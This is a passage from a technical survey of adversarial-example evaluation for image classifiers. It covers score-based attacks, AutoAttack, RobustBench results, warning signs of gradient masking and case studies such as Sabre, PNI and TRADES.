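- A defender can't compute p_A exactly and has to estimate it from samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label and the defender accepts an error chance of 0.1%, the radius is still only about 3.8σ.
- A larger σ can certify a larger radius, but it also hides more of the picture and lowers accuracy.
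- The certificate guarantees that the label stays the same, even if that label was wrong to begin with.
- It covers l2 perturbations and becomes much weaker when converted to a bound per pixel.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy for l2 perturbations up to 0.5. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and others raised this to 71% by using a pretrained generative model to remove the noise before classification. A 224 × 224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so changing each by about 0.0013 reaches an l2 distance of 0.5. Against an attacker who may change every pixel, the certificate therefore covers changes of about a third of one intensity level per value. Athalye and colleagues allowed eight levels in their attack on random resizing.

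## Checking defences with attacks that use only output scores

BPDA, EOT and reparameterisation all repair or replace a gradient, so the attacker first has to work out what is wrong with it. A score-based attack doesn't require that diagnosis, because it runs the whole defended model on slightly different images and compares the scores, which works even if some layers have no derivative. Evaluators who have the weights can therefore use such an attack to look for adversarial examples that PGD missed. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) applied this idea in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* to several of the defences that Athalye and colleagues were attacking at about the same time.

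### Estimating a slope from scores

The margin on an image is the logit of the true label minus the highest logit among the other labels. It is negative when the model gets the label wrong, so the attacker tries to lower it. The attacker can estimate the margin's slope for one pixel value by raising and lowering that value by a small amount δ and dividing the difference between the two margins by 2δ. ZOO, a 2017 attack, estimates slopes one pixel value at a time and, according to Dong and colleagues, uses them to run the Carlini-Wagner attack.

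SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an optimisation method from 1992, changes every pixel value at once. It draws a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1 and computes

g = v · [f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)] / (2δ)

It repeats this for n random vectors, averages the results and takes a step of size α, followed by the usual projection Π back to the allowed region:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) − α · (1/n) · Σ gᵢ ]

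Suppose an image has only two pixel values, both 0.50, and a margin of 0.05. The margin rises by 3 per unit of the first value and by 1 per unit of the second, but the attacker doesn't know these rates. δ and α are both 0.01, and the perturbation bound is 0.02.

1. The attacker draws v = (+1, +1). The margin is 0.09 at (0.51, 0.51) and 0.01 at (0.49, 0.49). The difference of 0.08, divided by 0.02, is 4, so the estimate is (4, 4).
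2. The attacker draws v = (+1, −1). The margin is 0.07 at (0.51, 0.49) and 0.03 at (0.49, 0.51), so the estimate is (2, −2).
3. The average of the two estimates is (3, 1), which is the true gradient.
4. The step leads to (0.47, 0.49), and the projection moves this to (0.48, 0.49). The margin there is −0.02, so the model now gives a wrong label.

Each estimate mixes in the slopes of the other pixels with random signs. In this example two draws cancel the mixing exactly, but a real image needs far more. If all 3,072 slopes of a CIFAR-10 image have the same size, the error in a single estimate is about 55 times the slope. Averaging 8,192 draws, as Uesato and colleagues did at each step, reduces the error to 0.6 times the slope and gets the sign right for about 95% of pixel values. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, the same number of draws gets only about 59% of the signs right. The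 attack can still succeed, because many small changes in mostly the right direction add up.

NES (natural evolution strategies) makes the same two-sided comparison but draws its directions from a normal distribution. Uesato and colleagues compared the three methods on an undefended ResNet-50 with a bound of 2/255, using 100 ImageNet images and up to 300 steps. The table gives the model's remaining accuracy under each method.

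| Estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

SPSA and NES perform almost equally well. ZOO is much slower because each of its estimates covers a single pixel value, so 300 steps of 256 estimates reach at most about half the values in the picture. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ZOO because Uesato and colleagues left out the shortcuts that its inventors used on ImageNet.

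Square Attack, which Maksym Andriushchenko and others introduced in 2019, uses random search instead of estimating gradients. It picks a random square region of the image and, for an l-infinity bound, pushes each colour channel in that region to the upper or lower limit of the allowed range. It keeps the change if the margin falls and otherwise discards it, then tries another square. The squares get smaller as the attack proceeds. Each attempt uses one query, and the changes are as large as the bound permits from the start.

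Newer attacks need fewer queries because they take search directions from a substitute model. Zheng and colleagues found that one of these, MCG, was the strongest score-based attack in their benchmark. An evaluator testing a private copy of a model has less need to limit queries and may prefer a method that doesn't rely on another network.

### Why a finite step can succeed where the gradient fails

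The exact gradient describes an infinitely small region around the image. SPSA compares the output scores for two images a measurable distance apart, so it can detect a change that the gradient misses.

The defence described earlier rounds pixels to eight levels, with a jump from 0.429 to 0.571 at 0.5. At a pixel value of 0.508, the rounding step has a derivative of zero. With δ = 0.01, SPSA tries 0.518 and 0.498, which the defence rounds to 0.571 and 0.429. A change of 0.02 in the pixel thus changes the classifier's input by 0.143, so the measured slope is about seven times the classifier's own. Roughly one pixel in seven is close enough to a jump to have this effect, and the measured slope for the others averages zero. Averaged over all pixels, the slope through the rounding step is about 1, which is the value BPDA substitutes for the step's true derivative.

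A jagged surface can be just as misleading to a gradient attack. Suppose the margin rises by 2 per unit of a pixel value but has a tiny ripple on top:

f(x) = 2x + 0.002 · sin(5,000x)

The exact slope is 2 + 10 · cos(5,000x), which swings between −8 and 12 and has the wrong sign at about 44% of points. The ripple never moves f by more than 0.002, so it changes the difference in f between two points 0.02 apart by at most 0.004. This keeps SPSA's estimate between 1.8 and 2.2. A larger δ would reduce the ripple's effect further, but would also blur bends in the surface that the attacker needs to follow.

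Some kinds of masking also defeat score-based attacks. If a defensively distilled network returned only probabilities, both queries used to estimate a slope might return exactly 1 for the true label and 0 for the rest, making the estimate zero. Uesato and colleagues avoided this by working with logits. Their attack may need more than 800,000 evaluations for one image, with 8,192 estimates per step and a limit of 100 steps, although it often finished in fewer than ten steps.

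### Obscurity

Uesato and colleagues wanted to separate how robust a model is from how well a particular attack can measure it. They define the true adversarial risk of a model with weights θ as its average loss when each image x is replaced by the worst image x′ in the allowed region S:

R(θ) = E[ max over x′ in S of ℓ(θ, x′, y) ]

In practice, researchers measure the loss on the image A(x) that some attack A returns:

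R_A(θ) = E[ ℓ(θ, A(x), y) ]

The model's obscurity to attack A is the difference R(θ) − R_A(θ). If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, obscurity is the measured robust accuracy minus the true robust accuracy. It can't be negative, whereas ordinary test error, measured on a random sample of images, is as likely to be slightly too high as slightly too low.

A model's obscurity to an attack can't be calculated exactly because the true risk is unknown, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on the obscurity. If a model keeps 60% accuracy under one attack and 10% under another, its obscurity to the weaker attack is at least 50 percentage points.

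Gradient masking is one cause of obscurity, but a model with good gradients can also be obscured to a badly chosen attack. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking, before running any test, whether the attack would find adversarial examples if they existed. A transfer attack often fails this check because, even with unlimited computation, it finds the best perturbation for the substitute, which may not fool the target. Gradient attacks also fail when the defence contains discrete steps or a very long computation.

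"Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks" calls a model transparent if some efficient attack comes close to measuring its true risk, and argues that designers should aim for this. A transparent model's weaknesses are easier to find before deployment. Transparency also matters for adversarial training, which would be impractical if the attack at each step required thousands of queries.

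### The guided denoiser

The high-level guided denoiser, by Fangzhou Liao and others, won the final round of the 2017 NIPS competition. It is an autoencoder, a network that takes in an image and produces another of the same size, and it cleans each image before an ordinary classifier labels it. Liao and his colleagues trained it to make the classifier's logits on the cleaned image match its logits on the original, unperturbed one. The more obvious method is to train the denoiser to match the original image pixel by pixel, but they found that the small errors this left grew as they passed through the classifier.

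The denoiser's designers called their strongest test white-box, but the attacker computed adversarial examples on the classifier alone and then passed them through the denoiser. When Uesato and colleagues replicated this test on ImageNet, the defended model kept 75% accuracy with perturbations bounded by 2/255.

Every layer of the denoiser has a usable derivative, so Uesato and colleagues needed no special attack. They treated the denoiser and classifier as one network and ran PGD through both, which reduced accuracy to 0%. The defence's obscurity to the transfer attack was therefore the full 75 points, even though the defence masked no gradients. The denoiser had learned to remove perturbations aimed at the bare classifier, which were the only kind the transfer attack produced. Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio had warned of this in 2014, when they found on MNIST that an autoencoder helped against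 attackers who ignored it, but that the autoencoder and classifier together were easier to attack than the classifier alone.

### Four more defences

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA against defences where they had reason to expect useless gradients, and better gradient attacks against the others. Against adversarial training, they also ran SPSA to check the results of PGD.

| Defence | Data set and bound | Original type of attack | Accuracy | Attack by Uesato and colleagues | Accuracy |
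|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | Transfer from the undefended classifier | 75% | PGD through the whole model | 0% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | Transfer from the undefended classifier | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | Gradients for 21 fixed patterns | 36% | Gradients over fresh random patterns | below 1% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | One-step transfer from the undefended classifier | 75% | SPSA | below 10% |
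| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

Several starting figures differ from those in the original papers. Xie and colleagues reported 32.8% for random resizing, but their bound of 10/255 was five times as large. They also counted only images that every model in a fixed ensemble labelled correctly, whereas Uesato and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random, including some that the model gets wrong without any attack. Comparing the 36% with the 32.8% therefore doesn't establish which attack was stronger.

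Song and colleagues had reported 46% for PixelDefend with an ordinary network at the same bound, under the strongest of their attacks. The 75% comes from a different version of the defence, in which Uesato and colleagues replaced the greedy pixel-by-pixel search with gradient descent. This worked once the generative model treated pixel values as continuous. They tested only 100 images because each evaluation was so slow. Sampling error on 100 images is about 9 points either way, too little to explain the 29-point gap. The change of version probably accounts for much of it.

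That finding also removes one argument for PixelDefend, that attackers would struggle to optimise the PixelCNN's probability. Uesato and colleagues tested this separately on a detector that rejects images to which the PixelCNN assigns low probability. When set to reject 1% of clean images, the detector caught 99.7% of adversarial examples from an attacker who ignored it. They then added the image's improbability to the loss that PGD minimises. The PixelCNN assigned the resulting adversarial examples higher probability than the clean images, and the detector caught none.

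Against adversarial training, by contrast, SPSA was slightly weaker than PGD and found an adversarial example that PGD had missed on only 0.2% of images. On most images, the two attacks reached nearly the same final margin. One-step adversarial training had failed a similar comparison. Uesato and colleagues call their evidence that PGD is close to the best possible attack here "far from conclusive". The evidence makes hidden gradient masking less likely, but both attacks start near the image and move downhill, so both could miss the same adversarial examples.

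### AutoAttack

These tests depended on researchers choosing a suitable attack for each defence. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein had seen papers that followed the published guidelines and still overestimated robustness, so they wanted a test that anyone could run without making such choices. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), they combined four attacks into a test called AutoAttack. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four attacks makes the model misclassify it.

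APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation bound, which let it explore the whole allowed region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best image so far. The only parameter left to choose is the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

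APGD-DLR works in the same way with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. Let z_y be the true label's logit, and z₁ and z₃ the largest and third-largest logits:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the first label correct, this loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so the inflated logits that hid the gradient in defensive distillation don't affect it. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the loss and tries nine wrong labels in turn.

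FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again for nine target labels. Square Attack, run with 5,000 queries, is the only score-based attack of the four. Croce and Hein included it for diversity, because it uses no gradient and so doesn't fail in the same cases as the other three.

The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of five of the tested CIFAR-10 models at a perturbation bound of 8/255 or 0.031.

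| Model | Reported | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| Neural level sets | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Replacement for the softmax loss | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
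| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

k-winners-take-all is the clearest case for a score-based attack. In each layer, this defence keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which units survive, so the output jumps about and the gradient says little about what happens a short distance away. FAB found nothing at all, since 79.28% is the model's clean accuracy. Square Attack, which makes large changes and keeps those that work, was the strongest single attack.

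APGD-CE failed on the neural level sets model because nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, the same problem that had defeated the early attacks on distillation. Croce and Hein showed that dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work again. On Mądry and colleagues' model, which has good gradients, Square Attack was about 9 points weaker than the strongest of the other three attacks. A score-based attack is therefore useful alongside gradient attacks but a poor replacement for them. On MNIST, however, Square Attack was the strongest of the four, or tied for strongest, on all nine models.

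Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for every model except one, where the difference was only 0.03 points and the original researchers had restarted PGD 180 times. Of the 49 models without randomness, 13 lost more than 10 points and eight lost more than 30. Smaller losses of 2 to 5 points were common among adversarially trained models. These show that the original attacks were slightly too weak, and they qualify the earlier view that PGD was near-optimal, but the models remain robust on most of the images on which their designers claimed robustness.

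### Where AutoAttack is unreliable

Randomised defences are the hardest to check with these attacks. If the margin in the two-pixel example varied with a standard deviation of 0.1 from one query to the next, the difference between two queries would have a standard deviation of 0.14. Dividing by 0.02 would turn this into an error of about 7 on an estimate of 4. A finite step averages out a fixed ripple but not noise that changes with every query, so the attacker has to repeat the queries, and the number needed grows quickly. The noise may also make Square Attack keep a useless change after one lucky draw.

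In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, the defence that adds random noise inside the network had withstood NES, and it did almost as well against SPSA, keeping 78.7% accuracy. A third score-based attack, NAttack, reduced its accuracy to 48.6%. NAttack learns a distribution of promising perturbations instead of estimating a gradient at a single point.

Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack for randomised models. They averaged 20 gradients per APGD step, as in EOT, and let Square Attack accept a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs. They left FAB out in most cases, since randomness easily undoes its minimal perturbations. This version gave lower accuracies than the original papers reported in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven of them. Nearly all of the improvement came from the gradient attacks. For example, JEM-10, which refines each image in ten random steps before labelling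 it, kept 79.32% accuracy under Square Attack but only 9.92% under the full set of attacks. High accuracy under the standard AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a randomised defence is robust.

AutoAttack is also fixed, so it doesn't adapt to a defence that defeats all four of its attacks. Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a later attack that outperformed it on 16 of 20 defences. That attack handles cases where one of the two logits in the margin has a much larger gradient than the other, which makes steps based on their difference follow only that logit.

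### Adversarial training on RobustBench

In 2020, Croce and others built a public leaderboard, RobustBench, around AutoAttack. They argued that a fixed set of attacks can estimate robustness accurately only if the leaderboard restricts which models it accepts. Models must be deterministic, have gradients that are generally not zero, and run no optimisation loop when classifying an image. These conditions exclude at least the plainest forms of the stochastic, shattered and vanishing gradients that Athalye and colleagues had described. The accompanying paper, *RobustBench*, also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack's output indicates that its accuracy figure may be too high. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that the leaderboard gives both each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known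 figure.

In November 2020, the best CIFAR-10 model at a bound of 8/255 had 65.87% robust accuracy, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model. Part of the gain came from extra training data, because a network with the same architecture as the best model reached 57.14% without that data.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the leaderboard held 98 models in this category. The best had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, so the attacks still changed its label on about 18% of all test images, at a bound that leaves most pictures looking the same to a person. The average robust accuracy of the 98 models was 53.44%. None dated from later than 2024, so the record was already about two years old. On ImageNet, where the leaderboard uses half the bound, 30 models averaged 46.69%.

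The leading model applies MeanSparse to a very large adversarially trained network by Brian Bartoldson and others, though *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists Bartoldson's network first. MeanSparse replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. Like rounding, this operation is flat over a small range, so the 1.6-point gain is more suspect than the 73.71% that came from adversarial training.

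Robust models are also still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. Bunzel reports 99.5% accuracy for the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, 5.9 points higher than for the most robust model. Across the category, adversarially trained networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture.

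## Warning signs of masked gradients and where they fail

Evaluators can prove that an attack missed adversarial examples by building and running a stronger one, but they can often find evidence with less work in the results they already have. Athalye and colleagues listed five patterns that suggest masked gradients. Each conflicts with something that should hold whenever an attack is working properly.

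### Five signs

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | Healthy result |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | An iterative attack can keep correcting its course, so it has probably got stuck | PGD leaves lower accuracy than FGSM at the same bound |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | The white-box attacker has all the black-box attacker's information and more | Gradient attacks leave lower accuracy than transfer and query attacks |
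| Unbounded attacks don't reach 100% success | An attacker with no limit can replace the picture with one of another class | Accuracy falls to 0% once the bound is large enough |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Random changes mostly cancel out, so a directed search should do far better | Where PGD fails on an image, 100,000 random points within the bound fail too |
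| A larger bound doesn't raise success | The larger region contains the whole of the smaller one | Accuracy keeps falling as the bound grows |

The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues does not mask gradients. Its designers ran all five checks, according to Athalye and colleagues, and their white-box attack did far more damage than their transfer attacks. Against thermometer encoding, transfer attacks did more damage than the white-box attack. Stochastic activation pruning showed a mild form of the last sign. In its designers' own tests, quadrupling the bound lowered its accuracy by about 5 points, compared with 35 for the undefended network.

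Some of these patterns can have causes other than masking. One-step examples often transfer better than iterative ones, so comparing the two is informative only when the attacker computes both on the defended model. Accuracy can also stay flat as the bound increases because of the attack's settings. Ten PGD steps of two intensity levels can't move a pixel by more than 20 levels, so raising the bound from 20 to 40 doesn't change the result. The reported accuracy is then too high, as it is with masking, but the remedy is to run more steps rather than use a different gradient.

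### Impossible figures at a security conference

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted a paper on Sabre, a defence that transforms each image before classifying it. Carlini (2024) argued in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that the Sabre paper's own results showed clear signs of gradient masking.

One figure showed Sabre with more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation bound of 0.5. Carlini's essay *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024) explains why no classifier can achieve this. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so every pixel is within 0.5 of mid-grey, and an attacker at that bound can turn all the test images into the same grey square. The classifier then cannot tell the images apart, and with ten classes it gets about 10% right. An evaluation that reports higher accuracy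 at this bound has used a weaker attack than this one. A bound of 0.5 is effectively unbounded for MNIST, so this is the third sign in the table, and a reader can spot it without running any code.

In another result, Sabre scored 83% on clean images and 94% under attack. Its designers replied that the defence removes noise from its inputs and so improves accuracy. Carlini answered that, if so, an "attack" that returned each image unchanged would do more damage than the ones in the paper. His answer seems decisive, because an unchanged image is always within the bound, so accuracy under the worst allowed change can't exceed clean accuracy, whatever the defence does to noise.

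A paper accepted at the same conference the year before made a similar claim. It reported an attack success rate of only about 30% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though a bound of 1.0 already lets an attacker replace any image with any other.

For Sabre, the cause was an error in the evaluation code, which wrapped the image transformation in BPDA. When Carlini (2024) removed the wrapper, the attack used the transformation's own gradient and accuracy fell to 0%. The transformation evidently had a usable gradient, which BPDA had replaced with a worse one. Carlini calls this gradient masking, although the attack code spoiled the gradients, not the model.

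The designers responded that their first code release had been incomplete, and published a version with an extra component that rounds pixel values. The code sets the rounding precision from the perturbation bound. At 0.3, the usual bound for MNIST, it rounds to whole numbers, which makes every pixel black or white. At 0.031 it rounds to tenths. MNIST digits are already nearly all black and white, so rounding them should remove much of the perturbation. On colour photographs, the rounding resembles the bit-depth reduction that BPDA had defeated in 2018. This time the evaluation lacked a BPDA wrapper that it needed around the rounding step. Carlini added one, again by changing one line, and robust accuracy dropped below baseline levels.

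By his account, the designers then said the fix needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10 but gave him neither code nor a description of it for six weeks. He published on 6 May 2024. Later that month they released new code with about 300 lines of changes, and he reduced accuracy to 0% again by commenting out one line during the attack.

The designers also said they had left the rounding out of their paper because it was not fundamental to the method and conference papers are short. Carlini objected that if the defence works only with the rounding, the paper should have described it, and if the rounding is inessential, the defence had already failed without it. The objection holds for the published paper, whose claims concern the method it describes. A later version might still work, but nobody had shown one that did.

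### A defence that passes the checklist

Sabre's results failed the checks badly, but a defence that passes them may still mask its gradients. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their signs might not cover every case of masking, but researchers began to use the list to clear defences of it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that used the list this way and offer one of them as a counterexample.

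The defence in question is parametric noise injection (PNI), which Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, had proposed as protection against both white-box and black-box attacks. PNI adds fresh random noise inside the network each time it runs. For an entry v of a layer's weights or outputs, it computes

ṽ = v + α · η, where η is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

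Here σ is the standard deviation of the values in that layer and α is a coefficient. If a layer's weights have a σ of 0.05 and α is 0.2, each weight receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The network learns α during adversarial training, so the noise settles at whatever level seems to help most against the training attack.

Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with and without PNI on 100 ImageNet classes. They also fine-tuned DeiT-S, a vision transformer, on all 1,000 classes. They attacked each network with ten PGD steps and five random restarts, first using one gradient per step and then EOT, with 25 noise draws for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S. The table gives their results for noise on the weights with one α per layer.

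| Network | Bound | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2/255 | 82.90% | 65.44% | not needed |
| ResNet-50 with PNI | 2/255 | 83.16% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 78.12% | 50.94% | not needed |
| ResNet-50 with PNI | 4/255 | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S | 2/255 | 71.61% | 42.33% | not needed |
| DeiT-S with PNI | 2/255 | 73.50% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
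| DeiT-S | 4/255 | 65.04% | 27.24% | not needed |
| DeiT-S with PNI | 4/255 | 68.77% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise appeared to add almost 10 points to ResNet-50's accuracy at the larger bound. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at each point, the noisy network was more than 6 points less accurate than the plain one. All 16 noisy networks, which differed in how the noise was placed and grouped, were less accurate than their noise-free counterparts under this attack. Averaging left the attack on the plain networks unchanged, because without randomness the 25 gradients at each point are identical.

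However, Popovic and colleagues did not run the five checks on their own networks. They rely on the original PNI paper for the claim that the defence passes them. Their results do confirm that it passes one, since PGD was stronger than FGSM on every noisy network (70.26% accuracy against 77.60% for the first one in the table).

Masking of this sort could escape the checklist. The signs are based on which attacks do better than others, so they detect a search that has broken down, whereas PNI only makes the search less efficient. A gradient from one noise draw still points roughly the right way, and an attack that follows it for ten steps partly averages the noise out. PGD therefore still beats FGSM, a larger bound still helps, an unbounded attack should still succeed every time, and random sampling still does far worse. A transfer attack would expose the problem only if it were strong enough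 to bring accuracy down to somewhere between 44.50% and 60.60%, and most transfer attacks on an adversarially trained network are weaker than that.

When black-box attacks beat white-box ones on a defence, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples and the accuracy measured with it is wrong. When none of the five patterns appears, the evaluator has ruled out the worst failures, but the accuracy figure may still be 16 points too high. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checks, but concede that some kinds of masking may still go undetected.

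### Masking by accident in TRADES

PNI and Sabre at least contain an unusual component that might make an evaluator suspicious. TRADES doesn't. Hongyang Zhang and others introduced it in 2019 as a form of adversarial training, and it became one of the standard methods. It trains a network by minimising

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities for the perturbed image x′ differ from those for the clean one, and β sets the weight of this difference in the loss. A PGD attack finds x′ during training.

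*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that some training runs produce networks whose accuracy is far higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. The effect is probabilistic, so the same settings may produce masked gradients in one run but not the next. Small batches, a low β, a high learning rate and a larger number of classes all make it more likely. The cause is presumably the same incentive that undermined one-step training. The network can apparently defeat an attack of about ten steps too, though this is harder.

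Researchers often save the training checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images. If gradient masking inflates that accuracy for part of a run, they will tend to pick a masked network.

To find such cases, the study uses a quantity called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which measures whether an attack has finished its work. Let x′ be the image that PGD returns and g the loss gradient there. For an l-infinity bound,

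FOSC = ε · ‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. This is how much more loss the attack could still gain inside the bound if the loss were linear around x′. Take two pixels, ε = 0.03 and g = (2, 1). If the attack has raised both pixels by 0.03, FOSC is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0 and nothing remains to gain. If it has raised the first and lowered the second, FOSC is 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06, because the gradient at the end of the attack contradicts the path that led there. On a jagged loss surface that happens all the time, so a high score points to masking.

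However, a low FOSC score doesn't guarantee that the attack worked properly. In a defensively distilled network, the gradient is exactly zero, so FOSC is also zero, even though the attack hasn't moved at all.

Some of the masked TRADES runs recovered on their own as training continued. That suggested treating masking by adding Gaussian noise to the training images whenever FOSC passes a threshold. Changing the settings or retraining can also work. Talluri has since built FOSC into an automated testing tool and reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did have masked gradients. The other 8% were false alarms, but these figures don't measure how many masked models the tool missed.

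### Diagnosing the attack

All five signs rely on the final accuracies. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) instead examines what happens during the attack. It describes six ways a gradient attack can fail, with an automatic check and a repair for each.

| Failure | What the check looks for | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | The gradient is zero or the computation gives an error | BPDA |
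| Stochastic or noisy gradients | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | EOT |
| Wrong image returned | The final image is harmless but an earlier one fooled the model | Keep the best image found |
| Attack stopped too early | The best loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
| Attack ignores part of the defence | The image fools the simplified model but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
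| Attack stuck in a bad region | The attack fails even with no bound | Change the loss |

The last check automates the unbounded-attack sign. The check for early stopping counts an attack as unfinished if its final ten steps produced at least 1% of the total improvement. For example, if the loss fell from 5 to 1 over the whole attack and from 1.2 to 1 in the final ten steps, those steps produced 5% of the improvement, so the attack should continue.

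Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries could return the wrong image. It kept the last image on the path even if that image was correctly classified and an earlier one was misclassified. In a reproduction of the original test of Guo and colleagues' random input transformations, this happened for 33% of the images.

The checks were applied to seven defences, using 100 images for each. Repairing the attacks reduced accuracy from 95% to 1% for defensive distillation, from 67% to 9% for k-winners-take-all and from 32% to 0% for the input transformations. An ensemble's accuracy fell from 48% to 0% when PGD ran for 100 steps instead of ten. Because k-winners-take-all has no randomness, its gradient was averaged over 2,000 randomly shifted copies of the image to smooth out the jagged loss surface. The checks flagged neither of the two evaluations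 considered sound, one of an undefended network and the other of an adversarially trained one.

Pintor and colleagues chose these defences mainly because others had already shown that the original evaluations were wrong, so the experiment shows that the checks detect known failures. They did not include PNI. The noisy-gradient check might well have caught it, since that check detects an unstable loss and its recommended fix is the same averaging that exposed PNI. However, the check would have worked only if the noise changed the loss by the required 10%.

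They also ran two versions of AutoAttack's APGD on six newer models, most of them from RobustBench. The unbounded attack failed on some images for every model, and for five of them it failed on between two and five of the ten images tested. They conclude that these robustness figures are unreliable, which is probably too strong. An attack that gets stuck far from the image has a real defect, but it has not necessarily missed anything within 8/255, and they report no attack that lowered the five models' accuracy. The sixth model is more worrying because it kept 90% accuracy and the unbounded attack failed on all ten images.

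RobustBench has added a flag for models on which the score-based Square Attack beats the gradient attacks. Like the warning sign it automates, the flag works only if the query attack is strong enough to find adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own checks, which they compare to software tests that can remove known bugs but can't show that a program has none.

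## The same defences under full and limited access

Automatic checks test for failures that someone has already described, but a new defence may make an attack fail in some other way. Evaluators therefore also need an adaptive attack, which is designed against a particular defence after that defence is fully specified. Running BPDA only because it broke an earlier defence doesn't qualify. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that almost no defence papers tested adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined.

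All thirteen defences were said to be robust to white-box attackers. Mahmood and colleagues tested four of them, along with five other defences, using attacks that did not use the models' weights. For those four, readers can compare how well attacks work with full access and with much less.

### Scoring the best attack on each image

Evaluators should combine the results of several attacks image by image, counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, its combined accuracy is 0%, even though its accuracy under either attack alone is 50%.

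Tramèr and colleagues attacked Ensemble Diversity, a defence that trains several networks together and rewards them for spreading probability differently over the wrong labels, so that one perturbation is less likely to fool them all. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small perturbation bound of 0.01. They had run PGD for ten steps, each a tenth of the bound, so a pixel starting at its original value could reach the bound only if every step went in the same direction. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Three attempts per image, with different random starts, reduced it to 7%.

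More PGD steps made no further difference, so they switched to the Brendel-Bethge attack. It starts from a misclassified image far away and follows the decision boundary towards the original, using gradients to choose its path. This left 5% of images correctly classified, and repeating the attack on those left 0%. The original evaluation had also used several attacks, but three of them were close variants of PGD. Similar attacks tend to fail on the same images, so combining them lowers the score very little.

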